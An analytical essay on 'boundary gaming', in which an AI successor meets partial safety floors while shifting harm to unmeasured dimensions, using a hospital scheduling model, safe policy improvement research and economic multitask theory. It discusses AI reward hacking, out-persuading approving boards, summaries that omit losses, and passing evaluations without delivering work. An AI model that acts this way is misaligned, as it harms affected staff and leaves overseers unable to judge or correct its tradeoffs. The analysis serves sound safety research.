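# How an AI successor can meet partial safety floors while moving harm elsewhere

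## What a partial floor is and how a successor can pass it while doing harm

Organisations now give AI systems decisions that used to be made by a person such as a ward manager, an institution such as a licensing office, or an older AI model. The earlier decision-maker is the predecessor, and the system that takes over is the successor. Much of the successor's value lies in deciding some cases differently, so whoever oversees the replacement needs a standard for telling improvements from harms.

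One proposed standard sets floors, which require an AI successor to do no worse than a stated baseline on each of a list of protected dimensions of its outcomes, such as safety or fairness. Every other tradeoff goes to someone with the authority to approve or refuse it. Few researchers have studied this combination of floors and approval by name. The closest work is in reinforcement learning and online product testing, and applying its results to AI successors in general is an inference.

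Suppose a hospital replaces its scheduling software with an AI system. The old software booked operating theatres, beds and shifts by fixed rules, while the successor plans them all together. The successor's only aim is to increase the number of patients treated (A). The hospital sets floors for patient safety (B) and fair access to treatment (C), so neither may fall below its level under the old software, but it sets no floor for staff rest (D). If the new schedule gives nurses less rest, the hospital's board has to decide whether treating more patients is worth it.

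### When the predecessor is itself an AI

A replacement is harder to judge when its predecessor is an AI that helps build it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean having AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Under partial deference, humans keep some of these jobs, such as strategy, and hand over the rest. The plan depends on a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation makes the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent. This is a stricter requirement than a floor, because each replacement has to be better than its predecessor.

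Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 percent, given a good first generation and a modest lead over rivals, perhaps a month. Much of the difficulty is in getting that good first generation, and Redwood concedes that the basin may be very hard to reach. It also concedes that nobody can effectively check an AI's work on making further deference go well. There would therefore be no dependable way to measure whether a successor meets a floor on wisdom.

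The older model might want floors of its own. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those it would create by doing so. The paper allows for exceptions, such as an AI that does not recognise the risk or one that has solved the alignment problem.

### Requiring no loss on any dimension

Pareto dominance means being at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It is attractive because no dimension gets worse, so nobody has to say how much safety an extra treated patient is worth.

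Reinforcement learning researchers have built algorithms for the "no worse" half of this idea, which they call safe policy improvement. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. In the basic version, as *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes it, one adopts a new policy only after certifying with high probability that it beats the baseline. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this rule to a driving system. A candidate policy takes over when a cautious lower estimate of its performance exceeds the current policy's score, and it then becomes the baseline for the next candidate. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) allows the bound to be either the latest policy's performance or the first policy's, which stays fixed. If the hospital kept its original software as the baseline, a third system could lose everything the second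 had gained and still pass.

All three of these compare policies on a single score. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) puts a floor under every score. The user weights the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted total. It may choose only among policies that, with high probability, do not fall more than a small error below the baseline on any objective. The team tested this on the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the clinicians' own practice as the baseline. One score rewarded survival, and the other penalised a policy for each treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar state.

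| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival weighted alone, no floors | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival weighted alone, both floors | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, both floors | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The scores are estimates from past records, and nobody used these policies to treat patients. Pursuing survival alone raised the survival score by half and doubled the use of rare treatments. Adding the floors prevented the increase in rare treatments but also removed nearly all of the survival gain. With equal weights, the algorithm found a policy that beat the clinicians on both scores, so improving both is sometimes possible. The last row also shows that a policy could meet both floors with a far higher survival score, so the floors alone did not cause the poor result in the row above. The cautious search missed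 that policy. Satija and colleagues warn that the equal weights were a lucky case, in which even the method without floors met both constraints.

Dominance gets harder to reach as the list of dimensions grows beyond two and becomes finer. Ordinary updates to language models, which makers usually judge by average accuracy, show this. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted "negative flips", test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Across five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems in a standard programming test, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8 percent. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60 percent for some updates and tasks, with more flips where the new model's overall advantage was smaller. If every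 test item were a dimension with its own floor, none of the five updates that Sheng and Lu studied would have passed.

The extreme case treats each person's welfare as a separate dimension. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a proposal in which delegates for all of humanity negotiate over what a powerful AI should do. Because that procedure would favour people who want to harm others, one suggested repair restricts the delegates to Pareto improvements, which make no one worse off. The post argues that anything a powerful AI does, inaction included, makes someone worse off, so the repaired rule permits nothing. Two people are enough to cause this deadlock if one objects to being punished for an offence and the other thinks a world run by an AI that leaves the offender unpunished is worse than a world without the AI. In a small group, a large enough gain might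 win everyone's consent, since people with hostile values trade with each other every day, but among billions, one person whom no gain would compensate is enough to block agreement.

The hospital's position is less hopeless because this argument concerns people, while dimensions such as safety and access average over people. A Pareto baseline can also work where it covers only the parties to one interaction. Research on "safe Pareto improvements" looks for changes to the instructions people give their AI agents that leave every party at least as well off as the default instructions would. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this research to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

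### Relying on approval

Endorsement is approval of a tradeoff by whoever has the authority to judge it, based on reflection rather than a fixed rule. It allows tradeoffs that dominance forbids. For example, the hospital's board can accept shorter breaks for a month during an influenza outbreak without first having a formula for how many patients justify how many lost hours.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, much as voters give power to elected representatives. The argument rests partly on idealised endorsement, the idea that if people would want an outcome after becoming wiser, they have a reason to bring it about now. Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would require stable preferences, a record of sound low-stakes decisions and strong evidence against hidden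 scheming, among other things. Bentham's Bulldog also opposes locking in present moral beliefs, which counts against floors, since a fixed list of protected dimensions preserves somebody's current view of what matters. But Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which current values govern the nearby region of space while AIs pursue the greatest value further away, and the protection for the nearby region looks much like a floor.

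Actual approval is weaker than idealised approval. The board may misread what a new rota does to night staff, or the successor may persuade it to approve the change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The experiments did not test how boards approve AI systems, but this advantage is still worrying for boards because a successor can produce supporting material for its proposals faster than any board can check it.

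Putting an older model in the board's place would not remove the problem. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), models gave up correct clinical decisions under repeated pressure, or after reading a plausible opinion that the experimenters had fabricated. An opinion was more persuasive when the experimenters claimed that the physician had a strong track record, although the model never saw the earlier cases. The paper does not recommend making models stubborn, because persuasion also corrects errors.

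Judges can also approve bad answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant imagines a funder that wants an AI to tell it whether its forecasts about AI are groundless, but whose judges keep awarding prizes to essays that reassure them. An AI trained on those awards will learn to reassure, and the judges will sincerely endorse every answer even though the answers are bad.

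### Combining floors with endorsement

The hybrid standard combines floors and endorsement so that each makes up for a weakness in the other. The endorser cannot waive the floors on the protected dimensions, so a mistaken or manipulated approval cannot give up safety. Changes on the remaining dimensions are left to endorsement, so that the floors do not forbid every useful change.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, give the closest formal counterpart to the floor half. Their method learns a policy from experimental data that maximises one goal outcome while guarding a chosen set of others. Write V for a policy's average result on an outcome. For every guarded outcome the new policy must satisfy

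V(new) ≥ (1 + w) × V(baseline)

where w is zero or negative. Setting w to zero tolerates no loss, and setting it to −0.02 tolerates a loss of 2 percent. That tolerance is the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that a "no worse" test lets through. The probability that the chosen policy breaks any of these inequalities must stay below a limit α that the user sets. In the authors' application a company wants to keep users by sending them text messages without a large rise in delivery costs. An outcome outside the guarded set appears in no inequality. If nobody lists the annoyance of the people who receive the messages, the guarantee holds however annoyed they become. The method also has no counterpart to endorsement, so nobody reviews such a loss.

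A partial floor is a set of floors that covers only some of the dimensions that matter. One reason every floor is partial in practice is that people do not know all the dimensions in advance. In the sepsis work, Satija and colleagues recount that others had trained an earlier model on patient survival, and people who later examined it found that it recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment. Adding a second score made sense only after that discovery.

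Other dimensions are known but hard to measure. Rarity of treatment is a rough stand-in for clinical implausibility, and the cut-off of ten cases is a judgment call. When the team instead deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 cases from the training data, the conventional algorithm's survival score dropped to 11.3, compared with about 66 for the clinicians, presumably because some uncommon treatments were good.

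Some dimensions have to be left without a floor on purpose. If the hospital put floors under staff rest, overtime costs, waiting-room comfort and everything else, it would be back at full dominance, with little room left to treat more patients.

### Boundary gaming

Boundary gaming means meeting every floor while moving harm to areas that no floor covers, whether or not anyone intends it. Harm can move by two routes.

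One way a successor can pass a partial floor while doing harm is to move the harm into the dimensions left to endorsement. The new scheduling system fits in more operations by shortening the gaps between shifts. Safety and fair access hold steady, but the nurses lose rest. The board approved "more flexible shift patterns" based on a summary that gave the number of extra patients but not the hours of rest the nurses would lose.

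The other way to pass a safety floor while doing harm is to damage something the floor doesn't measure. A floor protects a metric, such as the number of recorded incidents, which is distinct from the good it stands for. Under the old schedule, slack in the day let experienced nurses look in on recovering patients and teach junior colleagues. This work was an unmeasured correlate of the metric, meaning that it accompanied low incident counts but nobody tracked it. The new schedule removes the slack, so the visits and teaching stop, but it keeps the count steady by other means, such as booking the riskiest patients into the best-staffed hours. This is a case of the Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less closely linked to what it stands for once people or systems use it to make choices.

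Neither route requires a scheming successor. Suppose a vendor generates a thousand schedules at random, discards those that fail on safety or access, and installs the one that treats the most patients. The screening has removed schedules that treat more patients by worsening recorded safety or access, so the winner probably does it by worsening something else. Training can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever passes the checker, including outputs that pass by mistake. Participants in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* disagree over how much milder selection is. One argues that using a signal only to choose among finished models exploits its flaws far less than training on it does. Another answers that this depends on how many of the models that pass are safe. For the hospital, selection probably shifts harm to areas the floors don't cover more slowly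 than training would, but it does nothing to protect those areas.

The hybrid standard exists partly to permit moving losses into unprotected dimensions, so doing this is not wrong in itself. It is a legitimate tradeoff if the endorser would accept the loss after seeing it in full, and boundary gaming if not. Suppose the board learns how many hours of rest the night nurses will lose, for how long, and how many more patients would go untreated under a gentler schedule. If it would then refuse, the successor has gamed the boundary, even though the board signed the approval. This test does not apply to safety itself, because the floor leaves the board no discretion to accept losses there.

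The test is hard to run because nobody can show the board an unmeasured loss, and losses on the second route usually haven't been measured. More disclosure does not always help, because AI systems seem to persuade through the sheer quantity of information they provide. A short account of who loses what, with figures the board can check without the successor's help, comes closer to showing the loss in full than a very long report from the system seeking approval.

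## Why protecting some dimensions pushes costs onto the others

A floor can push harm elsewhere only when the dimensions compete for something scarce, such as nurse hours, theatre time and beds in the hospital. A nurse who spends an extra hour on an operation has one less hour to rest. But if the old software left theatres empty by mistake, the new system could treat more patients by filling them, without making anyone worse off.

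An AI system's own computing capacity can also be the scarce resource. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that splits a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises a score the agent values, so more capacity for the task leaves less for the services. In the paper's software example, the agent might use capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software its owner wanted.

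### The hospital on a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI pursues only some of the things its designer cares about. In its running example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the designer's overall utility first rises and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

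The same constraint can describe the hospital, with invented scores for patients treated (A), safety (B), fair access (C) and staff rest (D):

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

No score can go below zero. Because scores are squared, each further point uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 5 to 6 uses 11 units, and going from 9 to 10 uses 19. The old software scored 5 on every dimension, which used up the whole budget and gave a total of 20.

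One possible successor, the throughput-only successor, maximises A and gives the other dimensions no weight. Another, the balanced successor, weights all four dimensions equally, but the hospital requires it to raise A to 7. Each can run with no floors or with floors that hold B and C at 5.

| System | Floors | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
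| Throughput-only | none | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Throughput-only | B and C | 7.07 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 17.07 |
| Balanced, A must reach 7 | none | 7 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 19.37 |
| Balanced, A must reach 7 | B and C | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 18 |

The floors help with the throughput-only successor, but with the balanced one they shift harm onto staff rest. The throughput-only successor takes all of the staff's rest with or without floors, so the floors can only protect safety and access. The balanced successor needs 24 more units of budget to raise A from 5 to 7. Without floors, it takes 8 from each of the other three dimensions, but with floors it has to take all 24 from staff rest, which had only 25.

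The hospital would struggle to tell which successor it had bought, because with floors in place the two have the same safety and access scores and treat nearly the same number of patients. They differ mainly in their motives, which would show up only if the hospital changed the targets or the budget.

The example makes the floors look worse than they might be in practice, because real predecessors rarely achieve the highest total their budget allows. The old software's even split already gives the highest total possible with a budget of 100, so any change lowers the total.

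### The shadow price of a floor

In economics, a constraint's shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint is relaxed slightly. If the hospital lowers the safety floor from 5 to 4.9, the balanced successor can raise staff rest from 1 to 1.41. For very small changes, rest rises by five points for each point of safety given up, a net gain of four, so the shadow price of the safety floor is 4.

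The loss is large because the floors have left staff rest so low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term "sensitivity" for the extra utility an attribute yields per unit of budget. In the hospital, all four sensitivities start at 0.1 under the old software. With the balanced successor and two floors, the sensitivity of staff rest rises to 0.5 while that of safety stays at 0.1, so the hospital is taking resources from where they would do the most good.

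A binding floor also has the same effect on a successor's choices as extra weight in its objective. The balanced successor gives safety and rest a weight of 1 each. The floor adds its shadow price of 4 to the weight on safety, so the successor acts as though safety mattered five times as much as rest. That ratio results from the floors, the target for A and the size of the budget, not from a decision by anyone at the hospital.

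For the throughput-only successor, the shadow price is measured in patients treated. Lowering the safety floor slightly would raise A by 0.71 times as much. This figure leaves out staff rest because the successor's objective does, so a hospital that used it to decide whether to keep the floor would miss the main harm. Taking away the last bit of rest also adds almost nothing to A. If the hospital required D to be at least 1, A would fall only from 7.07 to 7, and the total would rise from 17.07 to 18.

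### When leaving something out leads to loss

Two theorems by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise the throughput-only case. In their model, a person's utility increases with every attribute. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and raising any attribute tightens it. Each attribute has some minimum. The AI receives a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

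Under Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the AI could lower an ignored attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and get a higher score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome, because the minimum might be harmless or the gains elsewhere might be worth more than what was lost.

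Theorem 2 shows when optimising an incomplete proxy leads to bad outcomes. It requires that, for any level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level u, any proxy that leaves out some attributes, and any one of those attributes, there is a threshold for the attribute's minimum. If the minimum lies below that threshold, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds, so if the condition fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy and some path of optimisation.

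This applies to every optimisation algorithm, because it depends only on where the optimisation ends up. The condition typically holds when each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last. For example, treating more patients has diminishing returns if the most urgent cases come first and later patients benefit less.

The theorems have no separate term for floors, but a floor can be modeled as a higher minimum. Theorem 1 then implies that an attribute with a floor will drop exactly to that floor if the AI does not pursue it. If the hospital sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 percent on safety and access, the throughput-only successor will use the whole margin, lowering both to 4.9 and raising A to 7.21.

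Theorem 2 also holds when only some attributes have floors. Its proof keeps every other minimum fixed and lets a single ignored attribute fall, so one attribute without a floor is enough for the theorem to apply, if that attribute can fall far enough. Floors at the old level on every attribute would keep utility from dropping below where it started, but the standard would then be full Pareto dominance again.

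How far an unprotected dimension must fall to make the total worse than the old software's depends on the case. In the example, staff rest cannot fall below zero, and with a large enough budget, the total stays at or above the old software's 20 even when rest reaches zero. The theorem's guarantee applies to the limit of optimisation, and it doesn't estimate the damage from a successor that stops earlier.

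Giving the successor an objective that includes everything does not necessarily avoid the problem the theorems describe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that the original model covers only proxies that omit attributes, although a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be too simple. They find conditions under which such a proxy is also disastrous. In a simpler version of their model, an AI controls two railway switches. It agrees exactly with its human designers about three of the four possible settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

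These results show that a harmful objective can pass a given test of similarity to human values, but not how often training would produce one. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a successor is balanced just because its objective includes staff rest.

### What a bigger budget changes

A more capable successor may be able to do more with the same staff, for example by predicting which operations will overrun. In the model, this raises the budget above 100.

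As the budget grows, the balanced successor soon no longer needs to cut anything. At a budget of 110, it can meet the target and both floors with staff rest at 3.32. The total is then 20.32, slightly better than under the old software, although the nurses are still worse off. At 124, it can treat 7 units of patients and keep the other three dimensions at 5. Relaxing the floors would then bring no improvement, so their shadow price is zero.

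The throughput-only successor spends any extra budget on more patients, so staff rest stays at zero however large the budget gets. At a budget of 124 its total is 18.60, and it overtakes the old software only above 150. Without floors it would need a budget of more than 400 to do that, so the floors help a lot here, though they don't help the nurses. Above 150 the hospital as a whole is better off, and a board that looked only at the total might never ask about rest.

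Greater capability therefore removes the pressure that floors create to move harm elsewhere, but it doesn't correct an objective that ignores some dimensions. How much spare capacity a predecessor leaves has to be measured. The clinicians in the sepsis study by Satija and colleagues seem to have left some. In such cases, a successor can meet a partial floor without moving harm elsewhere, although it may still move some.

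### Economists on measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied a similar problem in employment long before anyone studied it in AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They started from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of teaching the basic skills that the tests covered.

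Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward rate p for the measured task when nobody can measure the other one:

p = (b₁ − b₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂))

Here b₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and b₂ is the same for higher-level thinking. The terms c₁₁ and c₂₂ measure how fast the teacher's cost of extra effort rises on each task. The product rσ² is the teacher's dislike of risk times the noise in the test. The formula applies when the teacher still puts some effort into both tasks.

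The term c₁₂ determines whether rewarding one task harms the other. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is negative when they are complements, meaning that effort on one lowers the cost of effort on the other. If b₁, b₂, c₁₁, c₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1, the best reward rate is 0.5 when the tasks don't affect each other. It drops to 0.29 when they are substitutes with c₁₂ at 0.5, and rises to 0.86 when they are complements with c₁₂ at −0.5. The best rate can be negative when the unmeasured task is valuable enough and is a strong enough substitute for the measured one.

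Partial floors work better when protected and unprotected dimensions are complements. Tired nurses make more mistakes, so cutting rest may make it harder for a successor to stay above the safety floor, which would then protect some rest as well. The budget in the hospital example doesn't include this link. If the link were strong, the throughput-only successor would leave the nurses some rest, but only as much as it needed for the safety score.

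Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure some parts of the builder's work, such as finishing on time, but not others, such as courtesy and attention to detail. If the unmeasured part is essential and the builder can move attention freely between the two, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the builder's attention to the schedule.

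The result depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the employer prefers. A throughput-only AI has no such willingness. If the hospital stopped rewarding it for treating patients, it would have no reason to protect staff rest instead. Fixed pay has an AI counterpart only if the successor already gives some weight to the unmeasured dimensions.

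### How inevitable is the shift?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI and make a much stronger claim. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. The main proof assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are finite.

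They describe the agent's behaviour by effective weights. Let w be a dimension's true importance, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the true objective. The effective weight is

λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension the evaluation covers,

(1 − λ)w for a dimension it leaves out.

Wang and Huang divide the effective weight by w and call the result the distortion index. Every dimension outside the evaluation has the same index, 1 − λ, which is always the lowest. Many of the models that score AI outputs are open to inspection, so a developer could estimate the index before deployment.

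The hospital's budget is a special case of this model in which each score is the square root of the effort spent on it. Let all four true weights be 1 and let λ be 0.5. Suppose the evaluation overrates throughput, slightly overrates safety and access, and ignores staff rest.

| Dimension | Weight in the evaluation | Distortion index | Score on a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated (A) | 2 | 1.5 | 6.92 |
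| Safety (B) | 1.1 | 1.05 | 4.84 |
| Fair access (C) | 1.1 | 1.05 | 4.84 |
| Staff rest (D) | none | 0.5 | 2.31 |

The ideal score on each dimension is 5, so staff rest falls well short, as the proof requires. But the example contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, that a dimension with an index above 1 gets more than the ideal effort. Safety has an index of 1.05 but still scores below 5, because throughput has a higher index and the budget is fixed. The index is a sound guide to which dimensions the agent will neglect most, but an index above 1 does not guarantee that a dimension gets enough effort.

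The larger problem is that the proof and the floor use different baselines. Wang and Huang prove that the agent underinvests relative to the ideal way of spending the same budget. A floor compares the successor with its predecessor, which may have had a smaller budget and spent it badly. The old software happened to be ideal for its budget, so the two comparisons give the same result in the table. If it had already left the nurses with a rest score of 2, the successor's 2.31 would be an improvement. Human managers and older systems are also judged by incomplete evaluations, so many predecessors will have neglected the same things.

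Extra capability can also make up for distortion, though it may take a lot. With the weights in the table, the successor's total passes 20 once its budget reaches 112, but staff rest returns to 5 only at a budget of about 470, nearly five times the original. Between those budgets, the successor could be better overall than its predecessor while leaving the nurses worse off.

Wang and Huang conjecture that as an agent becomes more capable and its budget grows, the principal's welfare rises until the agent starts spending resources on making its evaluation less accurate, after which welfare may fall. They acknowledge that effort on a measured dimension may benefit a correlated one that nobody measures. They show that a shortfall from the ideal is inevitable, but whether a successor does worse than its predecessor on an unprotected dimension depends on its budget, its weights and how good the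 predecessor was.

Wang and Huang's argument about tools is more worrying for successors, because they tend to have access to more tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 aspects and twenty give at least 210, so an evaluation budget that only doubles when the number of tools doubles will cover a shrinking share. This is convincing if the pairs need separate checks. Wang and Huang also claim that distortion grows without bound, but this assumes a steady relationship between coverage and distortion that their main proof doesn't establish. More unchecked aspects make an unnoticed loss more likely, but they don't determine how large the losses will be.

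### Remedies from the theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are to keep the AI from changing the attributes its objective omits and to update the objective as the world changes. The economic theory suggests changing the incentives or the agent.

The most direct approach is to ask for less of what is easy to measure. Suppose the hospital asks the balanced successor for 6 units of patients treated instead of 7, with both floors still in place. Staff rest then rises from 1 to 3.74 and the total from 18 to 19.74, because the seventh unit caused most of the harm. Cross and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their own model and favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises. One such design, the quantilizer, picks from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one.

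Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer who cannot measure results well can instead restrict what an agent may do. Many offices ban personal phone calls, since a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. The hospital could similarly forbid the successor from shortening the gap between shifts. This would block one route to lost rest without the hospital having to measure rest, though the successor may find others, such as making each shift more intense.

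Another option is to split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if workers put in different amounts of effort, one should do all the tasks that are easy to monitor and another all those that are hard to monitor. Strong incentives for the first worker then cannot draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. The hospital could let the AI schedule operations and leave the nurses' rota to someone with no throughput target. But the operating schedule largely determines when nurses must work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognise this kind of limit, since a worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed within a single task.

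When nobody can split the decision, the employer can choose an agent who cares about the part that is hard to measure. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed resource between two dimensions and knows more than the owners about what each division would achieve. In this model, owners do best with a manager who values the less well-measured dimension more than they do. The owners can then strongly reward the well-measured dimension, while the manager's own preferences protect the other from neglect.

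When both dimensions are equally variable, the ideal bias has a simple form:

α − a* = (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

Here a* is the share of resources the owners would like to give the first dimension by default, and α is the share the manager would choose without incentives. The correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each metric tracks real output, and c and k measure how much the manager and the owners, respectively, lose by departing from their preferred shares. Suppose the owners want an even split, ρ₁ is 0.9, ρ₂ is 0.1, and c and k are both 1. The owners should then hire a manager who would give the first dimension only 30 percent without incentives. Under the best pay contract for each manager, this one gives it 50 percent on average, as the owners want, while one who shared the owners' preferences would give it about 63 percent.

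Owners should choose a manager who shares their preferences, rather than a biased one, if the manager has no useful private information, if the metrics are pure noise, or if the metrics measure output perfectly. Most AI replacements probably meet none of these conditions. For example, an AI scheduler will often know more than a hospital's board about the consequences of a rota, and the hospital's metrics will be informative but incomplete.

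Even a partial concern for staff rest would help a great deal in the hospital. If the throughput-only successor gave rest half as much weight as patients treated, with the two floors still in place, it would choose 6.32 units of patients treated and 3.16 of rest, raising the total from 17.07 to 19.49. But concern for rest is of little use if the hospital also sets a demanding target. Even the balanced successor, which gives rest its full weight, has to cut rest to 1 to meet the floors and a target of 7 units of patients treated.

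Choosing such an agent is also harder with AI than with people. A firm can look at a manager's career for signs of what she cares about, but a developer would have to train an AI to have that concern and then test for it, using some measure of the dimension that is hard to measure. If the developer trained on a poor measure of rest, the successor might pursue the measure instead of rest itself, which would recreate the original problem.

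## What happened when schools, hospitals and polluters were held to partial targets

The theory doesn't establish how often real organisations move harm elsewhere when someone protects only part of what matters. Governments have often tested this unintentionally, by regulating one kind of pollution, holding schools accountable for only some subjects, or penalising hospitals for one kind of failure. Four well-studied cases give some idea of the answer, though none involved an AI, and most of the rules demanded an improvement, whereas a floor only forbids a decline.

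### Pollution that moved from air to water

Under the US Clean Air Act, a county falls out of compliance when any of its air monitors records pollution above the national standard. The state must then cut the county's air pollution, partly by setting emission limits and equipment requirements for individual plants. The rules on water have more gaps. The Clean Water Act lists 126 priority pollutants, while the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of releases reported by large plants, covers 689 chemicals. A regulated plant can therefore face strict limits on what it releases into the air but weak or no limits on what it releases into a river.

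*Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) used the inventory to compare changes at plants after they were regulated with changes at unregulated plants over the same years. Air emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of the monitor that recorded the violation, which suggests that regulators concentrate on those plants. There, airborne particulates fell by 38 percent and releases to water rose by 105 percent. These percentages make the shift look larger than it was, because plants on average release about six times as much to air as to water. A plant that started from that ratio would have added a little under half a pound to the water for every pound it kept out of the air.

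Part of the explanation is that a scrubber cleans exhaust by spraying it with water and chemicals, and the plant then has to put the dirty liquid somewhere. Gibson cites a power plant that responded to lawsuits over air quality by installing scrubbers and then dumped the waste into the Allegheny River.

Companies also moved pollution between sites. When an average plant was regulated, unregulated plants owned by the same company raised their air emissions by 13 percent. There were many more unregulated plants than regulated ones, so the increase cancelled 57 percent of the company's reduction. The published version of the study, Gibson (2019), reports a rise of 11 percent.

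Earlier studies had found little sign of a shift from air to water. Gibson gets similar results by counting every plant in a non-compliant county as regulated, but that method mixes the few plants that changed with many that did not. Gibson's own finding is less certain because plants mostly report estimates from engineering models, not measurements, and because the water result loses statistical significance at some other distance cut-offs. However, plants that emit nothing into the air, which the rule should not affect, showed no rise in water releases.

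*From air to water*, a later study, found a similar pattern in China after a policy tightened air pollution control in selected cities. Regulated firms cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 15.9 percent, but their emissions of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, rose by 11.0 percent.

The Clean Air Act may still have been worthwhile despite these shifts. Gibson does not estimate the harm from the extra water pollution but thinks the costs of such shifts are plausibly smaller than the benefits of cleaner air. The US Environmental Protection Agency put those benefits at $22 trillion for 1970 to 1990.

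### Subjects with and without stakes in Chicago

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago's public schools attached consequences to a standard exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a grade. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils met the national norm in reading, and its teachers could lose their jobs if it did not improve. Scores in science and social studies had no such consequences.

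Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with other cities in Illinois and the Midwest. Relative to those cities, maths scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.25, which are large gains for a school reform. Science and social studies scores rose a quarter to half as much, and weaker pupils gained less in them than their stronger classmates did. Jacob concludes that schools moved resources away from these subjects, particularly for weaker pupils.

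A floor under science would not have caught this, because average science scores went up. Schools seem to have made an extra effort and put most of it into the subjects that counted toward their targets. Science may have received less than its fair share of that effort, but the figures don't show that it ended up worse off. The same distinction, between falling short of the ideal and falling below the predecessor, weakened Wang and Huang's argument.

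Schools could keep low scores out of the count by placing weak pupils in special education, and the share of pupils there rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent. Schools also held back more pupils in grades where the new policy did not require it. These decisions may have harmed some pupils, depending on whether the placements suited them, which Jacob leaves open.

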